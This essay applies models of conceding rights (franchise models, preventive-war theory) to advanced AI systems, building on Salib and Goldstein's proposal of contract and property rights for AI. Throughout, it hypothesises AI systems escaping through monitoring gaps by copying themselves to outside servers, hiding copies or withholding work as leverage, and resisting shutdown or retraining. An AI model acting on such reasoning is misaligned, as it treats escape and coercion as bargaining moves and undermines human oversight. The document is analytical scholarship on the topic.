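# Transitory and rising threats in models of conceding rights to AI systems

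## What the models assume about power, threats and promises

Models of concession, a branch of political economy, are meant to explain why people who hold power sometimes give part of it to people who could otherwise take it by force. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed the best-known ones to explain why ruling elites in many Western countries extended the right to vote to the poor. Related work in political science deals with preventive war, where a state facing an increasingly strong rival has to decide whether to fight while the odds are still good. Both may also apply to AI. If AI systems come to pursue goals of their own and become hard to control, humans will have to decide what, if anything, to concede to them and when.

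The two literatures reach different conclusions because they assume different threats. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor can revolt today but probably not tomorrow, so they can't trust the elite's promises. In models of preventive war, the doubtful promises come from the side that is growing stronger. Most of the mechanism is the same in both, and a simple numerical example is enough to show how it works.

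An incumbent holds formal power and can grant or refuse concessions to an excluded party, which has no formal power but may be able to revolt. In each period the two divide a benefit worth 1. Both care somewhat less about the future than the present. With a discount factor of 0.9, a benefit of 1 next period counts as 0.9 today, and a benefit of 1 the period after that counts as 0.81. An endless stream of such benefits, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 today, of which 1 comes from the current period and 9 from all later periods.

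Either party can also fight. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, the political scientist Robert Powell assumes that fighting destroys all of the current benefit and a fraction of all later ones, and that the winner eliminates the loser and keeps whatever survives. If that fraction is a fifth, 7.2 of the 9 still to come survives, and a party with an even chance of winning can expect 3.6.

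Franchise models often represent the threat of revolt differently. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), written for the Nobel that Acemoglu and Robinson shared with Simon Johnson, contains a simplified version in which a revolt always succeeds, but how much of the economy is left afterwards varies. This makes little difference to the excluded party's decision, which depends on how much it can expect from a revolt compared with what it gets by staying quiet.

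### Why informed parties would ever fight

War in this example leaves the two sides 7.2 in total, and peace leaves them 10. Many peaceful splits give each side more than 3.6, and any of these is better for both sides than fighting. If both sides know this, it is hard to see why they would fight. Powell calls this the inefficiency puzzle. Economists met the same problem in strikes, which also cost both sides money.

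One answer is that each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other doesn't, and has reason to bluff. A party may then offer little, risking war to get a better deal if the other side is bluffing. Powell accepts that this may explain how many conflicts begin, but he doubts that it explains the long ones. A quarter of civil wars last ten years or more and a tenth last over twenty-five, according to figures he takes from the political scientist James Fearon, and after a few years of fighting the two sides usually know each other's capabilities well. He calls the shift from studying information problems to studying commitment problems a research "bet" and acknowledges that it is unproven.

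A commitment problem arises when a deal that both sides prefer to conflict fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. Suppose the excluded party has an even chance of winning a fight today, and both sides know that this will drop to one in ten next period and stay there. Fighting now is worth 3.6 to the excluded party. Suppose also, as in Powell's basic model, that the incumbent makes all the offers and the excluded party can only accept or fight. Next period, the incumbent will offer no more than the excluded party could expect from fighting at the worse odds, which is 0.72, or about 0.65 in today's terms. The most the incumbent can add now is the entire current benefit, 1, for a total of about 1.65. Because this is less than 3.6, the excluded party fights. Each side then expects 3.6, although both would have preferred a split of 4 and 6 if anyone could have enforced it.

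Peace breaks down because the odds drop. If they had stayed even forever, a payment of 0.36 each period would have kept the peace (0.36 divided by 0.1 is 3.6), and the incumbent would have continued to pay it out of self-interest.

The war in the example depends on who makes the offers. The incumbent could secure 6.48 by fighting next period, so a bargaining rule more generous to the excluded party might leave it as much as 3.52 of the 10, which would be enough to prevent the war. Powell's stricter condition, that power shifts by more than the whole surplus that peace saves, guarantees a breakdown under any bargaining rule. He concedes that a shift of this size "may seem substantively suspect", since a side that sees itself losing power can usually offset some of the loss by spending more on arms. The logic is sound, but it requires a large, rapid shift in power, and whether one occurs has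 to be established separately for any real case.

Still, the mechanism appears in varied settings. Powell finds it in Acemoglu and Robinson's account of coups, where a rich elite overthrows a democracy during a slump because it knows that its chance will pass and that the poor will then break their promises of low taxes. He also finds it in nonviolent party politics, where a party that expects to lose office for a long time may lock in a rigid policy, even though it would prefer a flexible one if it were sure of staying in power. Either side can face the problem. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that reformers may sincerely offer to compensate an elite for stepping down, but have no reason to pay once it has done so.

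### Power, concessions and the month of January

De facto power is what a party can obtain by force or disruption, whatever the law says. Pickers on a fruit farm have it if they can walk out while the fruit is ripe. De jure power works through rights and institutions. If the farm is a co-operative whose members vote on how to divide the takings, their votes give them de jure power.

A lasting right guarantees benefits even in periods when its holder poses no threat. A farmer who fears a walkout at harvest might pay the pickers a one-off bonus. This temporary transfer prevents a walkout that week but gives them no claim to anything later. The farmer might instead sign a contract that gives them a share of the farm's income all year round. That is a lasting right, because they are still paid in January, when there is nothing to pick and a walkout would hurt nobody.

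This works only if the concession lasts. A contract that the farmer can cancel in January is no better than a one-time bonus. Acemoglu and Robinson's first franchise model assumes that democracy stays once the elite introduces it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences defends this assumption by arguing that parties and trade unions grow up around the vote and would fight to keep it, and that the masses gain more control over the army than they had before. The later model drops the assumption and allows coups. Applying the argument to a new kind of right raises the question of what would protect that right in the way that unions and control of the army are said to protect the vote.

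### Three shapes of threat

An excluded party's de facto power can follow different paths over time. The invented figures below show, for each of five periods, its chance of winning if it revolts then.

| Threat | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitory | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Standing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rising | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

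A transitory threat exists in some periods and not in others. Its row in the table shows one possible random sequence, since the parties know roughly how often a window of opportunity opens but not when the next one will. A standing threat exists in every period. A rising threat is one that both sides expect to grow, so its row shows a forecast they already share in period 1.

How a party expects its power to change matters at least as much as how much power it has now. A party with a transitory threat is as strong in period 1 as it will ever be, so it has a strong reason to use its strength before it fades, unless someone can make later benefits secure. A party with a rising threat is at its weakest in period 1 and would rather wait, while the incumbent is under pressure to act early. Political scientists call this a preventive motive, a reason to fight now because one expects to be relatively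 weaker later. With a standing threat, neither side gains or loses by waiting, so neither has this reason to act early.

The categories have no sharp boundaries. A window that opens in nearly every period is close to a standing threat, and a party's strength might well fluctuate from month to month while growing over the decade.

### Humans and AI systems in these roles

Salib and Goldstein (2026), a legal scholar and a philosopher, propose a concession of this general kind in their *Virginia Law Review* article *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They would give advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims (sue for compensation when someone wrongs them). Corporations already have all of these rights. The purpose is to keep humans safe, and any benefit to the AI systems is a side effect.

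The models concern AI systems that have goals conflicting with human ones and can reason about what others will do. These systems are moderately powerful, meaning that humans can't reliably control them but they couldn't defeat humanity without risk. Under present law, such a system is its developer's property, and the developer may delete or retrain it at will. The developer has good commercial reasons to do so, since any computing time the system spends on its own goals is lost to the developer. The system can't achieve any goal once someone has switched it off.

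Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, humans and AIs, each of whom can attack the other or ignore it. If both ignore, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if both had ignored each other. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which in Powell's terms is itself a commitment problem.

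Salib and Goldstein think the obvious remedy, a right not to be shut down, would fail because it is a plain transfer from humans to AI systems. Humans would always be tempted to take it back, especially if they expected the systems to become stronger, and the systems would know this. Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. In the article's illustration, each exchange is worth 3 to each party, and an attack ends trade for good. After 1,667 exchanges, each party's total gain passes the 5,000 that a successful attack would have brought, so patient parties do better by trading. Mutual attack remains possible because a party that expects an attack still does best to attack.

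That count ignores discounting, which according to Salib and Goldstein would in general just mean that cooperation needs more exchanges. But with a discount factor of 0.9 per exchange, an endless run of 3s is worth only 30, so no number of exchanges will bring it to 5,000. The argument works again if trade is frequent enough. With 167 exchanges in every period and a discount factor of 0.9 per period, the stream is worth slightly more than 5,000. The payoffs are schematic, so the exact number of exchanges doesn't matter much, but the proposal needs either a great deal of trade or very patient traders in addition to a long future.

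The model also works only if humans have something AI systems want to buy. Salib and Goldstein expect this to remain true for longer than most people think, because even a system that is better than humans at everything may prefer to save scarce computing power for its most valuable work and hire people for the rest. They would also withhold some rights from AI systems altogether, including the rights to improve and copy themselves.

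In the terms of the concession models, humans are the incumbent and AI systems are the excluded party. A revolt is what Salib and Goldstein call an AI attack, which is any strategy by which the systems might stop humans from pursuing human goals. They expect it to be all-out, since a half-hearted one would invite reprisals. De facto power is broader and would include lesser disruption, such as AI systems sabotaging work or copying themselves to servers that the developer doesn't control. Humans can strike too, by shutting systems down, retraining them or bringing them under total control. A concession of a block of computing time in return for one finished job would be a temporary transfer, while enforceable ownership of computing power and earnings would be a lasting right, provided that it held even when humans could safely confiscate both.

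Salib and Goldstein build on the literature on war, citing Fearon and Powell and discussing the preventive motive under its popular name, the Thucydides Trap. They do not use Acemoglu and Robinson's franchise models, so applying those models to AI systems is an inference, and the models do not fit perfectly. The concession in a franchise model is a political right, and Salib and Goldstein make no strong prediction about whether AI systems should have political rights. They observe that foreign companies and resident non-citizens often enjoy secure contracts and property without a vote, because a government that taxed them too heavily would lose the trade. But without a vote, which would give them a hand in setting policy, their contract rights last only as long as the other side profits from the relationship. On the fruit farm, the pickers would get their January money only if the farmer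 expected to need them in summer.

Another difference is that developers routinely retrain AI systems, whereas no elite could rewrite what the poor wanted. However, treating "AIs" as a single player may be less unrealistic than treating "the poor" as one. Salib and Goldstein suggest that millions of copies with identical goals would in effect be one decision-maker if they could coordinate.

The models do not depend on whether AI systems are conscious. When Salib and Goldstein attribute goals to a system, they mean only that its actions tend to bring about certain states of affairs, and the players in the older models have goals only in that sense. The models do need a party that ranks outcomes, anticipates what the other side will do and gives some weight to later periods. A system that cared about nothing beyond its current task would have a discount factor of zero, so a lasting right would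 be worth no more to it than a single payment.

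## The case for lasting rights when a threat is transitory

A lasting right costs the party that grants it more than a one-off payment, so a self-interested ruler needs a good reason to grant one. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson ask why the rich gave the poor the vote when the poor would clearly use it to tax them. Their answer is that even the largest payment the elite can make may fail to prevent a revolution, because a revolution may be worth more to the poor than one year's payment.

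### Who moves when

The model has two players, a rich elite and a poor majority, who interact over an unlimited number of periods. It treats each group as a single player on the grounds that revolutionaries can deny a share of the spoils to anyone who did not take part.

At the start of each period, both sides learn whether the threat of revolution is high or absent. It is high with probability q, whatever happened in the period before. The elite then either extends the vote to the poor or keeps power and sets a tax rate. Tax revenue is shared equally among everyone. Next, the poor decide whether to revolt. If they don't, and they now have the vote, they set the tax rate. Production takes place at the end of the period.

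In the model, a revolution always succeeds if the poor attempt it. They permanently take over the country's capital and the elite loses everything, but the upheaval destroys some or all of that capital. Enough survives in a high-threat period to make revolution attractive, while nothing survives in a quiet period, so the poor never revolt then. Taxes can't take everything, because if the rate is too high, people switch to work at home, which the state can't tax.

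In a quiet period the elite sets taxes at zero, because paying would gain it nothing. In a high-threat period it will pay whatever it must to prevent a revolution, its worst outcome, up to the ceiling on taxes. The poor can work this out in advance, so they know that whatever the elite pays now, it will pay next period only if the threat is still there.

Giving the poor the vote solves the problem because they then set the tax rate in quiet periods as well as dangerous ones, so redistribution no longer depends on the elite keeping a promise. This is why Acemoglu and Robinson call the franchise a commitment to future redistribution.

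### When the largest possible payment is too small

A simplified version of the original model, with invented numbers, illustrates when payments fail. As before, the two sides divide a benefit worth 1 in each period, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the excluded party revolts in a high-threat period, it gets a share w of the benefit forever, which is worth w/(1 − 0.9), or 10w.

Without granting a right, the most that the incumbent can credibly offer is everything in threat periods and nothing in quiet ones. The excluded party gets 1 now and an average of q in each later period, and those later payments are worth 9q today. Transfers therefore prevent a revolt only if 1 + 9q is at least 10w. Dividing by 10 gives

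(1 − 0.9) + 0.9q ≥ w.

Suppose that w is 0.6 and q is 0.2. The left side is then 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28, less than half of what is needed. Even if the incumbent offers all it has today, the excluded party does better by revolting.

Now suppose the incumbent can grant a right that guarantees a floor b in quiet periods, and still transfers everything in threat periods. This adds 0.9 × 0.8 × b to the left side, and the condition becomes 0.28 + 0.72b ≥ 0.6. The right prevents a revolt if b is at least about 0.44. At that floor, the incumbent keeps 4 of the total of 10. It would keep nothing after a revolution, so it prefers to grant the right.

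The floor that the excluded party needs depends on how often it expects to be dangerous:

| Chance of high threat (q) | Left side with transfers alone | Floor needed in quiet periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | none |

The original condition has the same structure. Let D be a poor person's income per period in a democracy, R the income per period after a revolution, T the net transfer when the elite taxes itself to the limit, and β the discount factor. Transfers are enough if

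D − β(1 − q)T ≥ R.

The term after the minus sign is the value of the transfers the poor would have voted themselves in future quiet periods if they had the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson show that the two sides of the condition are equal at a threshold, q\*. If q is below q\*, the elite extends the vote the first time the threat is high. If q is above q\*, the elite keeps power and pays just enough each time, because frequent threats make later payments believable. In the simplified example, q\* is about 0.56.

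Inequality raises the threshold, because the poor gain more from seizing a rich elite's capital than from taxing it. A low ceiling on taxes also makes payments less effective. If the ceiling is low enough, even the vote is worth less to the poor than a revolution, so a perfectly secure right can still fail because it delivers too little. Acemoglu and Robinson rule this case out by assumption, but it matters to anyone applying the model elsewhere.

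### Whether a reputation could replace a right

In the basic solution, both sides respond only to current conditions, not to past behaviour. If they could respond to past behaviour, the poor could demand payments in quiet periods too, by threatening to revolt at the next opportunity if the elite ever stopped.

Acemoglu and Robinson drop this restriction in an appendix and find that such threats help, but only up to a point. An elite that breaks its promise can wait for the next high-threat period and then extend the vote. The poor will accept, because by then democracy is better for them than revolution. So the elite's punishment for cheating is having to extend the vote later, and probably much later if threats are rare. This gives a second threshold, lower than q\*. Promises alone can prevent revolution between the two thresholds, but below the lower one only extending the vote can.

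In the numerical example, an incumbent that promises the floor of 0.44 and keeps the promise can expect about 4.6 from a quiet period onwards. It can expect about 6.1 if it stops providing the floor and grants the right when the next threat appears, so it breaks the promise. The incumbent loses no more by granting the right than by keeping the promise, whereas the elite in the original model loses more by granting the vote and so has some reason to keep its promise.

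### Britain's Reform Acts

Acemoglu and Robinson read British history as a series of concessions to a threat that came and went. Years of unrest, from the Luddite riots to the Swing riots of 1830, preceded the Reform Act of 1832, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament that his principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Lord John Russell tried several times in the 1850s to extend the vote further, but the House of Commons saw no need until after a sharp economic downturn and the Hyde Park riots of July 1866. The Act of 1867 increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million and gave working-class voters a majority in every urban constituency, and a further Act in 1884 doubled the electorate again. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to almost 19 per cent in 1927. The Act of 1832 fits the model less well than the later ones, since it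 left 23 million people without a vote and the electorate was still only 813,000. In the formal model, enfranchising a group too small to win elections has no value as a commitment. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that a version with a middle class could accommodate gradual reform.

### Repression as the alternative

The elite in the first model can pay or share power, but it can't fight back. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) adds the option of using an army. In this later model, the threat comes in recessions, when the poor have less income to lose from disruption. Each member of the elite can pay a fixed sum every period for an army that removes the threat completely, and will do so if the sum is less than democracy would cost him in taxes.

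In the numerical example, the right leaves the incumbent with 4 out of 10. An army that cost less than 0.6 per period would leave it with more, so the incumbent would rather spend over half of the benefit on soldiers than concede.

The elite's response therefore depends on the level of inequality. When inequality is low, the elite can buy the poor off with temporary transfers. When it is higher, transfers fail and the elite extends the vote. When it is very high, the elite has so much to lose from democracy that it prefers to pay for repression. Acemoglu and Robinson mention El Salvador in 1932 and Indonesia in 1965 as cases of repression. If the army is cheap enough, the middle range disappears, because any inequality high enough to make transfers fail is also high enough to make repression worthwhile.

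A transitory threat produces a lasting right only if force is also expensive. The model probably overstates how well repression works, since its army never fails or changes sides, but the basic comparison would hold with a more realistic army.

### How hard the right must be to revoke

By assumption, the elite in the first model can't take the vote back. In the later model, the rich can stage a coup during a recession. Democracy may still be safe, or it may survive only because voters cut taxes in recessions to keep the rich from rebelling. In the most unequal societies, democracy is repeatedly lost and restored.

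Even a democracy that the elite will eventually overthrow can prevent a revolution if the poor still expect more from it than from revolting, as Acemoglu and Robinson assume they do. The right therefore doesn't have to be permanent, but it may have to be very durable. In the example where revolt is worth 6, a right that pays 0.7 in every period might carry some chance of being cancelled by the incumbent in each later period, leaving the holder with nothing afterwards. The right is worth at least 6 only if this chance is below about 2 per cent. If a period is a year, the holder must expect the right to last about fifty years on average. A right to the entire benefit would still be worth 6 with a yearly risk of about 7 per cent.

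Making the right more generous to compensate for the risk can backfire. In the later model, the rich gain more from a coup when democracy taxes them more heavily. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that the poor might do better to write a limit on taxes into the constitution, so that the rich would have less reason to overthrow democracy. They concede that such a limit may not be believable either, since constitutions can be amended. A workable right has to be large enough to satisfy its holder and small enough for the incumbent to tolerate, and there may be no right that is both.

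Whether democracy lasts also depends on whether people expect it to. People who think democracy will last make investments that pay off only under democracy, such as building up foreign trade. A coup would then destroy more income, including that of the rich, which makes a coup less likely. If people expect a coup, they don't make these investments, so a coup would destroy less income. Acemoglu and Robinson show that either belief can prove correct in the same society.

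### Payments, computing power and property for AI systems

The argument might apply to an AI system that discovers a gap in its developer's monitoring. The engineers will close the gap within a few weeks, but until then the system could copy itself to servers outside the developer's control. The developer offers it a large block of computing time to use for its own goals if it doesn't escape. Whether the offer is enough depends on what the system can expect after the gap is closed. If such gaps are rare and a successful escape would be permanent, even a very generous block of computing time may be worth less to the system than escaping. Transfers failed under these conditions in the numerical example.

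The system is in one way in a weaker position than the poor in the franchise model, where the elite at least pays the current period's transfer in full. Salib and Goldstein note that under present law an AI system can't make an enforceable contract, and its owner may confiscate whatever it earns from a bargain. The offer of computing power would therefore count as a reliable temporary transfer only if the system received the computing power before it gave up its chance to escape.

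Property protected by the courts would be closer to a lasting right. An AI system that owned servers and a bank account could keep pursuing its goals after the monitoring gap had closed, which is equivalent to having a guaranteed minimum in periods without a threat.

The nearest historical parallel in this literature is land reform, which also gives people a lasting income without giving them political power. In the later model, Acemoglu and Robinson show that an elite may redistribute assets to avoid extending the vote. They cite South Korea, which redistributed half of its agricultural land under a 1949 reform, and Taiwan, which redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. Both governments feared that communists would exploit rural discontent, and both countries stayed undemocratic long afterwards.

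The model treats such reforms as irreversible, but its own historical examples include reversals. In Chile, 43 per cent of the land that Salvador Allende's government had expropriated was returned to its former owners or otherwise removed from the reform. In Venezuela, a military government repealed the 1948 land reform law as soon as it took power. Land gave the poor an income, but no control over whether they could keep the land. AI systems that owned property would be in the same position, since humans would still run the legislatures and courts.

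Property might still have some protection. Salib and Goldstein observe that judges are unlikely to ignore written law and that changing the law is slow and laborious. They treat a grant of rights as real in the short run but allow that humans might repeal it later. Their main safeguard is the profit humans make from trade. The argument about investment in the later franchise model suggests that this safeguard could grow, because confiscation would cost human businesses more as they came to depend on AI suppliers and customers. But the safeguard would grow in this way only if people expected the rights to last and invested accordingly.

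A right may be most vulnerable before it comes into force. Acemoglu and Robinson find that if land reform takes a period to implement, the elite may stage a coup in the meantime. They think preventing land reform was a central aim of the Brazilian coup of 1964. Similarly, a developer that expected a law granting AI systems property rights to take effect next year might retrain or delete the systems that stood to benefit.

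For AI systems, the equivalent of the army is control: monitoring, retraining and shutdown. In the imagined case, a developer that could close the gap today would do so and offer nothing. More generally, if control is cheap and reliable, human incumbents have no self-interested reason to grant lasting rights. The comparison of costs also implies that the more AI systems would receive, the more humans would be willing to spend on control instead. The case for lasting rights is strongest where humans can't get reliable control at an acceptable price and would give up relatively little by granting the rights.

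### Would a promise not to shut AI systems down be believable?

Salib and Goldstein examine a different kind of concession, which they call basic negative rights. These would protect an AI system from deletion and from retraining that changed its goals, but humans could still make it work full-time for them. In the article's game, a penalty for violating these rights makes exploitation less harsh. Neither side then gains by changing course, because AI systems get 1,500 if they obey but would get 1,000 if they fought back, and humans get 3,500 but would get 3,000 if they left the systems alone.

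Salib and Goldstein point out that this peace is fragile. It requires the systems to get more than 1,000 and humans to get more than 3,000. A total of 5,000 is enough for both, but when a one-sided attack yields only 3,999, there isn't enough, and no version of these rights can prevent conflict.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that AI systems would believe a promise of lasting rights, even if the calculation supports making one, because the promise is a pure transfer and humans may expect the systems to become stronger. The more generous the rights are, the more humans would gain by revoking them.

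Salib and Goldstein's argument and the franchise model both describe a commitment problem, but for different reasons. Acemoglu and Robinson's elite breaks its promises because the poor have become harmless. Salib and Goldstein, who do not assume that the threat from AI systems will fade, worry that humans will break their promise as the systems grow more capable, because they fear what the systems will become.

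Salib and Goldstein's point about transfers doesn't make the two arguments equivalent either. In the first franchise model, taxes below the ceiling waste nothing, so the vote is a pure transfer from the rich to the poor, yet it is believable. Temporary payments are also pure transfers, and the elite makes them willingly for as long as the threat lasts. An incumbent has a motive to break a promise that makes it worse off, but whether it does so depends on what the other side could do in response. In Salib and Goldstein's game, the other side can do nothing, because a successful attack permanently disables it. Humans could therefore be tempted to break the promise whenever a surprise attack is profitable, even if AI systems were going to stay exactly as strong as they are now.

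The remedy depends on whether the threat is transitory or rising. If AI systems distrust humans because the AI systems are about to lose their leverage, a right that humans can't easily revoke addresses the problem directly. If humans are tempted to attack because AI systems are growing stronger, humans could become more reluctant to grant the same right, since it would limit their options against a future rival. The AI systems would then need to make a promise that humans could believe, a problem Powell studies in cases of shifting power.

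A contract not to attack wouldn't help in either case because, as Salib and Goldstein explain, an attack might leave no courts to enforce it or no victim to sue. In the franchise model, the vote avoids this problem because it lets the poor set taxes themselves, so they don't need a court to enforce the elite's promise.

A promise not to delete a system might also offer too little, even if everyone believed it. Salib and Goldstein point out that a developer forbidden to delete an old model could still give nearly all of its computers to a successor, leaving the old model in existence but able to do almost nothing. In the numerical example, the excluded party needs at least 0.44 in every quiet period, but bare survival may be worth close to zero to a system whose goals require computing power. A system that mainly wanted to continue existing would value the promise more.

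Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning closely fits one version of the shutdown promise. Suppose a developer depends on a particular model today but will have a better replacement in six months. The model could cause serious disruption now but very little once replaced. It would have good reason to distrust a promise that it will still be running in a year, however powerful AI systems as a whole had become by then.

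## The case for delay when a threat persists or grows

A system that its developer will soon replace has to use its strength now or lose it. The franchise model implies that a party whose strength lasts may not need lasting rights, because it can repeat its threat at any time. Milkers on a dairy farm, for example, can walk out on any day of the year because the cows always need milking, so the farmer pays them in January for the same reason as in July, whatever the contract says.

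In the earlier example, a revolt was worth 0.6 per period, and transfers alone could prevent it if 0.1 + 0.9q was at least 0.6. When the threat was high in one period out of five, the sum was only 0.28. If the threat is high in four periods out of five, q is 0.8 and the sum is 0.1 + 0.72 = 0.82, so transfers are enough. The incumbent doesn't have to hand over the whole benefit, because transferring about 0.73 in each high-threat period and nothing in the others is worth as much as a revolt.

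With a threat in every period, the left side is 1, and a steady payment of 0.6 prevents revolt. The excluded party doesn't have to trust the incumbent, because it can revolt as soon as the incumbent misses a payment. Its patience also matters less, because transfers work for any discount factor if q is at least as large as the per-period value of revolt.

Acemoglu and Robinson call this result perhaps paradoxical, since it means that poor people are less likely to get the vote if they are well organised. The elite in their model prefers not to extend the vote because voters would tax the rich to the limit in every period. In the simplified example, a right worth 6 would cost the incumbent no more than a series of payments worth 6, but the incumbent can reduce the payments if the threat weakens.

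### Germany's welfare state

In the late nineteenth century, Germany had a strong labour movement and by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, the Social Democrats. Britain and France had no strong socialist parties. Yet Otto von Bismarck's government gave German workers a welfare state rather than political power, and full democracy arrived only in 1919. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that German workers were so well organised that they could believe promises of future benefits, so the elite had less need to share power.

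One complication is that all German men over 25 could vote after 1870. Acemoglu and Robinson discount this because landlords controlled rural voting and parliament could neither appoint ministers nor discuss foreign policy. They also offer a second explanation, using a version of the model where the rich grow richer over time. They suggest that German unrest came early, while inequality was still low enough for temporary payments to work. The German case alone isn't enough to tell whether frequent threats or moderate inequality explains the outcome.

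The welfare state may also not have been a temporary transfer. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theoretical work on why capitalism persists, calls it "a commitment technology" and lists constitutional social rights alongside the franchise as ways of making promises last. If German workers' insurance was hard to cancel, the elite gave workers a lasting right, though not a political one. Germany would then be evidence that a well-organised group can be pacified without a share in government, but not that temporary payments are enough. The difference matters for AI systems because Salib and Goldstein propose giving them property and contract rights, not votes.

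A temporary payment can sometimes permanently remove the need to concede a right. In Acemoglu and Robinson's growth model, one payment at the right time may give the poor enough income to start investing. Their wealth then grows as fast as the rich's, revolution becomes no more tempting, and temporary payments can meet every later threat. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest Indonesia after 1965 as an example, although their later article cites it as an example of repression. Indonesia's Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.41 in the 1970s to 0.30 in the 1980s under a long-lived undemocratic regime. Computing power that an AI system could invest might give it a similar stake in peace. The computing power might also make the system more dangerous, whereas the growth model keeps the frequency of threats fixed as the poor get richer.

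### Maximum and average threat

A challenger can be "stronger" in two senses. *Stronger Challengers can Cause More (or Less) Conflict and Institutional Reform* (2024), by the political scientists Andrew Little and Jack Paine, calls them maximum threat and average threat. A challenger's maximum threat is what it could get by force at its strongest moment. Its average threat also counts its weak periods. In the example, the maximum threat is the value of revolt in a dangerous period, and the average threat is that value multiplied by q.

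| Challenger | Maximum threat | q | Average threat | Left side | Are transfers enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.64 | Yes |
| Stronger at its peak | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.64 | No |
| Dangerous more often | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.82 | Yes |

The last two challengers have the same average threat, and both are stronger than the first. Only the one with the higher peak needs a lasting right. A high peak makes revolt attractive today, and a high average relative to that peak makes promises of later payments believable.

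Acemoglu and Robinson note that a large enough increase in the gains from revolution can force an elite to extend the vote even if threats are frequent. This may help explain why Germany's elite gave way in 1918. With army units in revolt and the economy collapsing, German workers could probably have gained more by force then than in any year under Bismarck.

### The cost of staying dangerous

Luis Angeles finds it "disturbing" that, in the franchise model, a society whose poor always held de facto power would never become democratic. *Democratization as a cost-saving device* (Angeles 2008) argues that the model wrongly treats threats as free. Marches, strikes and blockades take effort, and participants lose wages.

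In his model, the poor must threaten the elite in every period to keep receiving concessions, and each threat is costly. Democracy ends this cost because voting is free. A revolution also leads to democracy, but at a much larger one-off cost. With a discount factor of 0.9, the cost of making threats in all later periods adds up to nine times the cost of one threat. If a revolution costs less than that, the poor would rather revolt once than keep making threats, even if the elite offered to tax itself at the rate the poor would choose. The elite then extends the vote to avoid the damage from a revolution. If a revolution costs more, the elite can keep power by making concessions.

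Angeles thinks that this account also fits European history better. He cites a rise in the average vote for left-wing parties from 4.7 per cent in the early 1880s to 33 per cent in the 1940s, and concludes that working-class organisation mostly grew rather than fluctuating at random. The figures are weaker evidence than they look, because left-wing parties would have gained votes just from more workers being able to vote. But if he is right about the trend, workers won a lasting right while their threat was persistent or growing, and the result about frequent threats can't fully explain when rights are conceded.

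An AI system might have to hide copies of itself or withhold useful work to remain a credible threat. Both would use resources that it could otherwise put toward its goals. Humans would lose that work and have to monitor the system constantly, whereas in Angeles's model threats alone do not harm the elite. A persistent threat can prevent conflict without rights, but both sides might benefit from an arrangement that didn't require the AI system to remain dangerous.

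### Why a rising party would wait

Suppose the excluded party is growing stronger. A revolt today would give it 0.3 per period forever, but a revolt next period, or at any time after that, would give it 0.6. Revolting today is worth 3.0, while waiting until next period is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, even if the party receives nothing in the meantime. The excluded party will therefore not revolt today, even if the incumbent offers it nothing.

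By next period the excluded party will be strong enough to insist on payments worth 6, and it can revolt if they don't arrive, so the payments again don't depend on a promise.

The increase doesn't have to be this large. The payment needed today is ten times what a revolt now would bring per period, minus nine times what a revolt next period would bring. If strength stays at 0.3, the payment is 0.3. If strength rises to 0.32, the payment falls to 0.12, and above about 0.33 no payment is needed. Growth of a ninth per period is therefore enough to keep the excluded party quiet without payment, as long as it expects the growth to last.

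### The argument for delaying AI rights

If AI systems become more capable every year and expect to benefit from this, they have little reason to revolt early, when an attack would be least likely to succeed and would put those benefits at risk. During this time, humans wouldn't need to grant lasting rights to keep the peace, and they would have good reasons to wait.

One reason to delay is that humans can grant a right later, but they might not be able to take it back. A party with a transitory threat needs assurance that its rights will be hard to take back, but a party with a rising threat doesn't, and humans would still have to live with the consequences if the right turned out to be a mistake.

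Humans will also know more later. Suppose that the excluded party's strength will either rise to 0.6 next period or stay at 0.3, with an even chance of each, and that both sides will then know which has happened. An incumbent that had to fix a permanent right today, and wanted to be sure of peace, would have to guarantee 0.6 per period from next period on, which has a present value of 5.4. If it waits, it will have to concede either 5.4 or 2.7, an average of 4.05. The excluded party can also expect 4.05 from waiting, more than the 3.0 it could get by revolting. Waiting therefore reduces the incumbent's expected concession by 1.35 without provoking a revolt. Economists call this gain the option value of waiting.

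This benefit of delay depends on humans learning something useful in time. They might find out whether AI systems keep the same goals from one task to the next, or whether reliable control is affordable. They might also learn which kind of threat they face, which would help them choose a response. But waiting won't provide all of this knowledge. For example, humans can't learn whether AI systems honour contracts without letting some of them make contracts.

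A limited trial would be one way around this. A developer could let a system control a small budget for a year, with no commitment to renew. The trial wouldn't protect against a transitory threat, but a rising party doesn't need the arrangement to last. It would also recover some of the profit from trade, most of which is lost each year that AI systems lack contract and property rights.

### Where delay can fail

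The calculation so far covers only the excluded party's reasons to wait. The incumbent in the example keeps the whole benefit today but only 0.4 per period afterwards, so it may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage. Even if AI systems were willing to wait, humans might still attack them.

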